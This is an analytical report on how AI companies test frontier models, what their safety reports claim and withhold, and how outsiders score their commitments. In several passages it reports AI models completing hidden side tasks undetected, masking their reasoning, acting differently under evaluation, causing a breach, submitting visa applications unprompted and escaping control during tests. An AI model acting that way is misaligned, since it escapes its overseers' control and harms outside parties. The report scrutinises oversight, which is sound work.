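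The tests differ by stage. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitoring can catch it if it doesn't. Some of these tests replay records of real work with OpenAI's coding tool to see how the new model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and publishes a system card, and for its most capable models it also brings in outside testers. So OpenAI could truthfully report outside testing "before release" even if its own staff had been using the model for weeks.

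The early review matters because OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a big change in risk. The company has also learned that serious harm can occur before that move. The breach of Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and was caused mainly by a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A promise to test models before release would not have covered that model.

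In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier checkpoint, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The company's compliance document for California's and the EU's laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is narrower. It covers externally deployed models, but covers internal ones only in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight.

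Internal use can be part of the test. When Anthropic judged whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its researchers, the most important evidence was its staff's experience using the model before release. Weeks of ordinary work probably reveal more than a two-hour exercise. But this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to let staff use the model, so a company also needs a review before internal use.

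### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google and its critics disagreed about whether a model the public could already use counted as released. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March under the label "experimental", at first mainly for developers and paying subscribers. Within days, people with free accounts could use it too, but Google had not published a model card. Google said that the launch was experimental, that it had already run safety tests and red-teaming, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

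Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A fuller account of the safety tests followed later that month, and Google declared the model generally available in June.

At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argued that the launch had broken the promises Google made in Seoul. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and outside organisations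 that test each model.

Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. It also said it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March launch. The government's testers therefore saw the model before "release" only if that disputed term means general availability in June rather than the day the public got access.

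The critics have the better argument about the word "experimental". The label may warn users to expect mistakes, but it doesn't stop anyone from asking for help with a weapon, and the risk depends on who can use the model. Google's best defence is that a limited trial helps a company find faults before a wider launch, but that defence is weaker once anyone with a free account can join the trial.

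It is harder to show that Google broke the Seoul commitments. Google said it had tested the model before launch, and nobody showed otherwise. The Seoul text requires public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The companies' 2023 promise in Washington was more relevant because it called for a report on each significant public release, but it set no deadline either. A definition of deployment like the one in the letter would have settled most of the dispute.

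### Acceptable by whose threshold?

Companies use capability thresholds to help decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines these as levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new precautions. A company can therefore pass its own test by concluding either that the model is below the threshold, or that it may be above the threshold but the safeguards are good enough.

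The three best-known frameworks follow this pattern but use different names for their thresholds. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version). Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels in a report to the OECD. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

| | Example of a threshold | What lets the company go ahead |
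|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-2: the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel weapons | It judges that the model falls short, or that its safeguards keep the risk low |
| OpenAI | High, in biology: the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats | It judges that safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk |
| Google | Critical Capability Level for weapons, early 2025 version: the model could greatly increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties | A governance body inside the company finds the written safety argument adequate |

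Each of these passes is a judgement by the company, and no test score in the table is enough to decide it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Such a judgement can still have consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI announced at the same time that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Google uses an early-warning threshold below its critical level.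 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed that threshold for hacking in 2025, and Google said it was speeding up its work on safeguards in case a later version reached the critical level.

High scores on biology tests do not necessarily lead Anthropic to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic sets a benchmark of "notable capability" for each automated test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80. It also beat the expert average on the virology questions with images, exceeded the benchmark for RNA design, and outperformed a specialised biology model at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. It missed the benchmark only on the DNA screening test. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

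This is consistent, because designing a good RNA sequence is one step in a long project, and Anthropic treats these tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence of the larger ability. For known weapons, Anthropic instead assumed, as a precaution, that the model was already over the CB-1 threshold. The pass there depends on filters, access controls and security, which Anthropic believes make the risk "low, but still not negligible". For novel weapons, the pass depends mostly on experts' opinion that the model still lacks originality and judgement.

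It is hard to know what would count as a failure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, examined the next card, from November. Teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

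Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new system card, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. But he asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and doubted that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance. His complaint is fair because, although experts may be right to weigh many results together, a company that doesn't say beforehand which results would change its conclusion can always find a remaining weakness in the model and call it decisive.

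The test of political manipulation raises a similar worry. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 planned and ran simulated influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but the company knew before the test that the targets were simulated. Passing such a test shouldn't count for much if a high score can't count as a fail.

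The threshold for automated AI research is more explicit. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It no longer relies on its automated tests for this threshold because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It did not run these tests for Mythos 5.1.

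Anthropic again decided that the threshold did not apply to Mythos 5.2, and this time Mowshowitz objected. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is just short of a doubling, and the upper estimate is well above it. Anthropic can reply that the speed-up must also be sustained, but a central estimate so close to the threshold doesn't support much confidence that the model is below it.

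A company can also change its thresholds. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A revision may correct a badly drawn threshold, but it also means that "did not cross" has a slightly different meaning than in earlier reports.

### What Anthropic's "low" rating rests on

In November 2026, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 at "low". Misalignment means that a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend. Anthropic based this rating on a long argument rather than a single test. The argument appears in the August risk report, which Anthropic updates when it releases a new model.

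Anthropic bases the argument on eight claims. It says that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, and that their known bad tendencies should do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment across all its behaviour, and it expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It says that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known tendencies and from situational misalignment. It also says that it has considered the right threats, and that the risk of someone deliberately building a harmful aim into a model is low.

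Anthropic's argument depends heavily on its claim that hidden, severe misalignment is "very unlikely", because if that claim is wrong, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that its controls would prevent a catastrophe. Four kinds of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely". This reasoning works to the extent that they could not all mislead in the same way. A model that was good at concealment might make more than one of them misleading, so the claim about secrecy is also important.

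The evidence on secrecy has become less reassuring. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but judged that it did not raise the risk above the August assessment. Anthropic had already stopped rating the risk "very low" because it became less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

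Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2. The tests of behaviour deserve extra caution because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's card gives little idea of how large this effect is. "Low" is best read as a reasoned opinion about the company's models and controls together. Another company could not earn the same rating just by running the same tests, because its controls would be different.

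### Do the reports support their conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that companies mostly failed to connect their results to their conclusions. He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why a model's seemingly strong test results were signs of safety, especially for biology and hacking. He also wrote that they did too little to bring out their models' abilities and shared too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

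In *New website analyzing AI companies model evals*, Stein-Perlman examined OpenAI's conclusion that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet crossed the High threshold. OpenAI gave results from four biology tests of its model o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. These results seemed to suggest that o3 was dangerous, and OpenAI didn't explain what result would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman also thought that Anthropic had not brought out the full ability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it concluded that the model could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

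The 2026 reports partly address this criticism. Anthropic now sets out benchmarks, admits when a model exceeds them and explains at length why it still considers the model below a threshold. This gives readers an explanation they can dispute, which OpenAI barely provided for o3. Mowshowitz could challenge the finding on AI research because Anthropic had named a doubling as its test. But his question about biology is the one Stein-Perlman asked OpenAI more than a year earlier, and it still has no clear answer.

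The improvement is smaller for elicitation. Anthropic's card shows that more time and better material raised Mythos 5.1's scores, but it can't show how much higher they would go with even more time and better material. Someone else would have to repeat the tests with a different approach to find out. Companies also withhold some of the evidence that outside readers would need to judge the elicitation effort.

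OpenAI's proposal for safety cases comes closest to what Stein-Perlman asked for. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A good safety case would have to explain why a strong score doesn't imply danger. In September 2026 OpenAI still described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and offered only initial guidelines, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

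The largest change is that companies rely less on the claim that their models lack dangerous capabilities. Once Anthropic assumes that a model could help someone make a known biological weapon, it no longer has to argue that high scores on virology tests don't show this. It has to show that its safeguards work, which again requires drawing conclusions from failed attempts, in this case attempts to jailbreak the model (get it to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on how many people looked for one, how skilled they were and how long they had.

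## Have companies kept their testing promises?

By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence for every one of the main testing promises of 2023. For the other signatories, public documents usually don't show whether they failed to test or only failed to write about it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough attempt to find out, scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

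### How the scoring worked

The White House text contains eight commitments but no criteria for judging whether a company has kept them. Wang and colleagues picked out 30 phrases from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no question, called an indicator. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

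The researchers accepted only evidence that each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. They did not count press reports, leaks or outside analyses. They considered this fairer because it gave each company control over its own score.

Two of the four researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four then settled the rest by discussion. Two people awarding points at random, at about the same rate as in the final scores, would agree on half of them, so the initial agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

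The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Eight companies automatically got all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images because their main models produce neither. Without those 32 points, the average falls to 50%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. Membership was worth two of the 30 points, because the researchers counted the Forum as a channel for sharing information about risks. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September (69% against 45%). This may be because the commitments fitted the early signers' existing practices better, as Wang and colleagues suspect, so it doesn't show that signing early made companies more careful.

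### The promises about testing

Six of the 30 indicators bear directly on safety testing.

| Promise | What a company had to show | Who got the point |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Its own staff's work, distinct from outsiders' work, covering misuse, societal risks and national security | 7: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | A structured exercise for outsiders, with a description of what they did; a bug bounty is not enough | 8: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
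| Coverage of risks | Red-teaming for every risk the commitments name | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Sharing with government | A lasting arrangement for giving officials non-public safety information | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Reporting safety evaluations | Published evaluations of severe risks, such as weapons or child safety | 5: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Reporting adversarial testing | Published results, not only methods | 5: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

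The researchers had to write the middle column themselves, and other reasonable readers might have written it differently. For example, companies promised internal red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". Wang and colleagues took this to require all three. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point, because it hadn't shown that they covered those areas. A scorer who required only that the company red-team its models would have given it the point.

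The companies had promised only to "work toward" sharing information with the government. The researchers gave credit only for actual sharing through a lasting arrangement whose main purpose was safety, which excluded Senate testimony and software sales to federal agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic qualified because they had agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to new models before and after release.

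A company could score zero on the indicator for reporting safety evaluations without breaking its promise. Microsoft published safety results for its flagship, Phi-4, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it got no point. Companies had committed to report the evaluations they "conducted", so if Microsoft never tested Phi-4 for help with these weapons, it had no such results to report. If it did test and judged the results irresponsible to publish, the commitment allowed it to withhold them. Microsoft may not have had to report on Phi-4 at all, because Phi-4 is a small model and the July version of the commitments, which Microsoft had signed, covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier.

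In other places the scoring was generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their points for external red-teaming by taking part in a single public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, in August 2023, a month before they signed. The flagship models of Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI that the researchers examined came out in 2024, so nobody at the event could have tested them. IBM hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite model but got a zero because it didn't explain how the firm worked. IBM may well have done more external testing of its flagship than some of the companies that got the point.

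The gap between Google and Anthropic on coverage may also be smaller than it looks. Google described red-teaming for weapons and societal risks, but lost the point because it didn't cover the effects of connecting a model to tools. In explaining why Anthropic got the point, Wang and colleagues mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but they don't mention tools either.

### What a zero or a point can mean

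A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough published evidence, though sometimes the company had not done the work. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a zero for coverage partly because they found no sign that it tested whether its models could copy themselves. A Meta spokesperson had already confirmed in Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Meta didn't specifically test for self-replication, though it did test for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor.

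Apple scored zero for internal red-teaming because it didn't say which risks it had tested for, though it said that it red-teamed its models both by hand and automatically. The researchers found nothing relevant from Palantir, so an outsider can't tell whether it did any red-teaming. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they were keeping the other commitments, so a company with a zero for red-teaming may still have kept that promise privately.

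A point can be just as hard to interpret, because a company could earn one with a statement that nobody checked. Microsoft got its point for internal red-teaming by describing a team that looks for safety and security flaws in its latest models. The score doesn't reflect how long that team had with each model or whether anyone acted on what it found.

OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer relayed a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Neither account could affect the score, because Wang and colleagues assessed a later model, o1, and excluded press reports. The commitments also set no minimum amount of testing, so one rushed week might have been enough to keep the promise.

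The scores are good evidence of what companies disclose. They also show which parts of a promise a company has never publicly claimed to keep, so journalists and officials can ask about those parts. They are weak evidence of how well anyone tested, and they can't show whether the promise changed what a company did.

### Would better promises help?

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate commitments like these:

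- State a precise goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Fit each commitment to the company, or at least to its role in the industry.
- Require companies to report publicly on what they have done, for instance six months after signing.

The researchers' scoring of Palantir shows why it matters whether a commitment fits a company. One commitment asks companies to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. As far as the researchers know, Palantir doesn't develop frontier models. In their paper's summary, they give it zero on this commitment, and the average across companies is 17%. In their detailed results, they give it full marks by default, and the average is 23%. Readers can learn little about Palantir's security from either score.

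The White House accord of September 2026 does poorly on all three recommendations. It leaves its standard undefined and the findings unpublished, and it applies the same four layers to the chipmaker Nvidia as to Anthropic.

Companies can reply that more disclosure would sometimes harm security. A full account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Companies may also lack the authority to publish what they have shared with a government. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could be self-defeating. But they point out that at least one company had met each indicator on model weights, which suggests the others could disclose more without much danger.

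The security argument is weaker for most of what these scores measure, because a company can name the risks it tested for, the outsiders who helped and the version they used without publishing any result that would help an attacker. Salesforce and IBM might have earned the red-teaming points they missed by publishing another page of description.

### What newer scorecards add

Researchers have since produced scorecards that measure different things, so their results aren't a direct update of the 2024 scores. Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, risks and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It may have fallen partly because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI to the companies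 scored.

Individual companies' scores also fell sharply. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The lower score was for Llama 4, and Meta has since published a detailed safety report on a newer model, Muse Spark.

IBM received the highest transparency score of the 13 companies, according to Stanford University (2025), but Wang and colleagues gave it no points for red-teaming. Bommasani worked on both projects. A high transparency score is a poor guide to testing, because a company can be unusually open about its data and still publish little about how it looks for dangerous behaviour.

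The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals with testing more directly. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded them. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, the highest grade. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai failed.

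It is hard to tell from the grades whether companies kept their promises. The panel members used their own idea of good practice, not the text of any commitment, to judge companies, and they chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute is also an advocate. It counts whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, though not in the grade for risk assessment. The evidence it collected is more useful than the grades, particularly the survey answers from the five of nine companies that replied (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai).

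Four companies named outsiders who had tested their flagship models before release:

| | Outside testers | Were outside tests finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | UK AI Security Institute | Not specified |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and the American and British government institutes, among others | No |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Not specified |
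| Meta (Muse Spark) | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Scale AI | Yes |

OpenAI's answer on timing is the most informative. The company's outside testers finished only after many of its staff were already using the model, so the full test results came too late to inform the decision on internal use. The public might not have learned this if the institute hadn't asked.

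OpenAI and Google DeepMind also told the institute that they offer to pay outside testers regardless of their findings. Anthropic lets its testers publish after it has reviewed and possibly redacted their text. OpenAI's testers need the company's approval to publish results from pre-release testing.

Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The Future of Life Institute found no public account of such testing for xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. This doesn't prove that any of these companies broke a promise. Z.ai (then called Zhipu), xAI and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which mention outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Mistral and xAI also accepted the European code's stricter rule on outside evaluators, but companies report on that to the AI Office, and either company may have been able to use an exception.

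The institute found no mention of an independent expert review of the company's own safety evaluations for any of the nine flagship models. That has changed somewhat since June, because METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report in November. No company reported a controlled uplift trial on its flagship model either, although Anthropic had run such trials on the earlier Opus 4.6. A company can therefore keep a general promise to test each new model and still drop one of the most informative tests between releases.

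Some companies have also weakened their promises about how they will respond to a bad result. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is in tension with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds, because that promise has no exception for competition. Companies may still pause, as OpenAI did with some of its training in August 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence.

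Within months of the previous edition, from December 2025, Google and Meta disclosed more about their outside testers and xAI disclosed less. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Google had used outside testers without naming them, and it found no mention of any for Meta. Both companies now name theirs. xAI had said in the earlier survey that outsiders tested its model before broad internal use, but didn't name them. In 2026 it didn't answer the survey, and its model card doesn't mention outside testers. xAI may have stopped using them, or it may only have stopped telling the institute about them.

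## What do companies withhold, and what can outsiders no longer check?

xAI's outside testers are one of many things that readers of company reports may be unable to find out about. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result would hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of these gaps protect the public and some mainly protect the company. Readers often can't tell which, because the same information is missing either way.

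### What the reports leave out

A company may run a test and never mention it. Such cases are hard to document because they leave no public trace, so the known examples are milder. For example, Google mentioned its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch but didn't publish a model card until about three weeks later.

Companies also leave out the conditions of a test. IBM disclosed that an outside firm red-teamed its Granite model, but not how long the work took or whether the firm had access to a version without safeguards.

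Companies sometimes withhold the evaluator's name, as xAI did with its testers in 2025. Readers then can't look up the evaluator's expertise or funding, and journalists can't ask the evaluator whether the company described the evaluation fairly.

Even when a company names its evaluator, the public may see only part of the findings, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic's research. Companies also redact their own reports. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is shorter than the one METR read.

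A model can also change after testing. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 changed after some of its biological and chemical tests. If a company did not disclose such a change, readers would unknowingly apply old results to the changed model.

The largest gap concerns models that only the company uses. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which involved experimental models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

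These are one side's allegations, and "lost control" could mean anything from a minor breach of a test's rules to the attack on Hugging Face. Without details, the public can't tell how many of the 80 incidents were serious.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by rerunning public benchmarks on models that are open to customers. But they can't test an early snapshot, a version without safeguards or a model that never leaves the company unless the company grants access, and without that access the public has only the company's account.

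### How missing findings change a clean report

A simple calculation shows how much selective publication matters. Suppose that 10% of new models have some serious hazard. A test catches the hazard 80% of the time when it is there and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 models:

- 100 are hazardous, and the test catches 80 of them and misses 20;
- 900 are not hazardous, and the test clears 810 of them and raises a false alarm about 90.

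If companies publish every result, readers see 830 reports of "nothing found" (20 + 810). Of the models in those reports, 20 are hazardous, so a model with a clean report has a 2.4% chance (20/830) of being hazardous, about a quarter of the chance before the report.

If companies withhold half of their adverse findings, and the resulting reports look just like clean ones, 40 of the 80 correct warnings disappear, as do 45 of the 90 false alarms. Readers then see 830 + 85 = 915 clean-looking reports, and 20 + 40 = 60 of those models are hazardous. The chance that a model with a clean-looking report is hazardous is therefore 60/915, or about 6.6%.

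If companies withhold every adverse finding, all 1,000 models appear clean, even though 100 of them are hazardous. The chance that a model that appears clean is hazardous is then 10%, the same as before testing.

| Share of adverse findings withheld | Reports of "nothing found" | Hazardous models among them | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 830 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Half | 915 | 60 | 6.6% |
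| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. Only the publishing policy differs, and readers usually don't know which policy a company follows.

The effect also depends on which findings companies withhold. If they could identify their false alarms perfectly and withheld only those, a clean report would mean a 2.2% chance of a hazard (20/920), slightly lower than with full publication. If they withheld only the correct warnings, the chance would be 11% (100/910), higher than with no report at all. A company that sincerely believes it is removing only false alarms would, without further evidence, be wrong almost half the time, because 80 of the 170 adverse findings in this example are correct.

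A company can get a similar effect to hiding a failed test by testing repeatedly and reporting only a run that went well. If a hazardous model has a 20% chance of passing each run, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent runs (1 − 0.8⁵), and a safe model is almost certain to pass at least one. If every company reported only a clean run whenever it had one, about 7% of the models with a "nothing found" result would be hazardous. A company may have an innocent reason to repeat a test, such as a bug in the first attempt, so readers need to know how many runs there were and why the company discarded some.

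No one knows the error rates of real safety evaluations, so the percentages are only an illustration, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

### Good reasons for secrecy, and how far they reach

The strongest reason to withhold information is that publishing it could help someone cause serious harm. If a red-teamer gets a model to produce a workable method for making a pathogen, publishing the transcript would spread the method. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for maximum transparency with an exception for "selective disclosure". According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the argument in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should state clearly what a test is for and how it works, but withhold sensitive material such as weapons-related or hacking datasets and insights into jailbreaks.

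This reason justifies withholding what the model produced, but seldom the fact that a test took place, the number of attempts or the score. Anthropic, for example, publishes its models' scores on virology tests. There are exceptions, because announcing that a released model is unusually good at one kind of attack could draw attackers to it before the company has fixed the problem. That would justify delaying publication by some weeks, but hardly withholding the result permanently.

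Companies have a good security reason to withhold details of how they store model weights or isolate test environments, since a thief could use that information. A future model could use it too, because models learn from public text, and one that had learned how its developer's monitoring works might find it easier to avoid. But a company can usually report that testers got past a control, and that it has fixed the weakness, without describing the control in full.

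Trade secrets cover training methods and probably the prompts and tools that a company builds to get the best performance from a model. Protecting them conflicts with readers' need for some of this information to interpret a low score. But a rival would learn little of commercial value from the name of an outside evaluator or the news that a model failed a safety test. Trade secrecy is also the reason for withholding that deserves the most suspicion, because the company both decides what counts as a secret and benefits from keeping it.

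Publishing a test can also spoil it. If the questions and answers reach the public web, the next model may learn them in training, and its score will then partly reflect memorization. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep the questions private while they use the test, but they can still publish a few sample questions, the total number and the marking scheme. Outsiders can't check whether the private questions are any good, so it helps if somebody other than the company has seen them.

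### Remedies short of full publication

Reporting standards are most useful for fixing reports that leave out test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) because company reports often don't give outsiders enough information to vouch for the quality of chemical and biological tests. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of reporting that McCaslin and colleagues consider exemplary. Companies can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and critics can use it to assess the finished report.

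The first version covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology, and McCaslin and colleagues expect it to need updates as the science matures. Much of the information needed to meet it may already exist in a form that companies can share. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, several developers give many details of their evaluations to outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

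A checklist for describing tests does little to reveal tests that a company never mentions. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they begin, so that others can notice when a trial has no published result. An AI company could likewise list the tests it plans to run on its next model, without revealing the questions, and then account for each test in the system card.

A company that leaves something out can say so and explain why. In the example above, this would restore most of the lost information. Suppose companies still withhold half of their adverse findings but have to flag each one. Each of the 830 reports without a flag would again indicate a 2.4% chance of a hazard. Each of the 85 flagged reports would indicate a 47% chance (40/85), and no company would have published any dangerous detail.

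The notice has to be specific, though. Suppose companies also redact ordinary trade secrets from half of the 830 clean reports and word every notice the same way. Then 415 + 85 = 500 reports would carry a notice, and 10 + 40 = 50 of those models would be hazardous. A reader who saw a notice would again estimate a 10% chance that the model was hazardous. "We removed one result on biological weapons for reasons of public safety" is therefore much more informative than "this document contains redactions".

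A company can also write two versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the public could receive a summary or redacted version of an audit, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. The value of sharing the full report privately depends on what its readers can do. A regulator may be able to demand changes, and a board can stop a release, but neither helps the public judge a model unless it takes action or speaks publicly about what it read.

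Reports to government also tend to stay with the agency that receives them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The federal government has also begun to ask for some information. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's task force told AI companies in October to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. A State Department spokesman had earlier said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while it was being tested.

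Finally, an outsider can read the unredacted text and tell the public whether the redacted passages change the conclusion, as METR did for part of Anthropic's risk report. This handles the conflict between secrecy and trust fairly well, because the outsider doesn't have to reveal the passages. It doesn't help with material the company also left out of the full version.

### What California and New York require

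Two American states have turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must report on safety tests.

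The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. When it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this.

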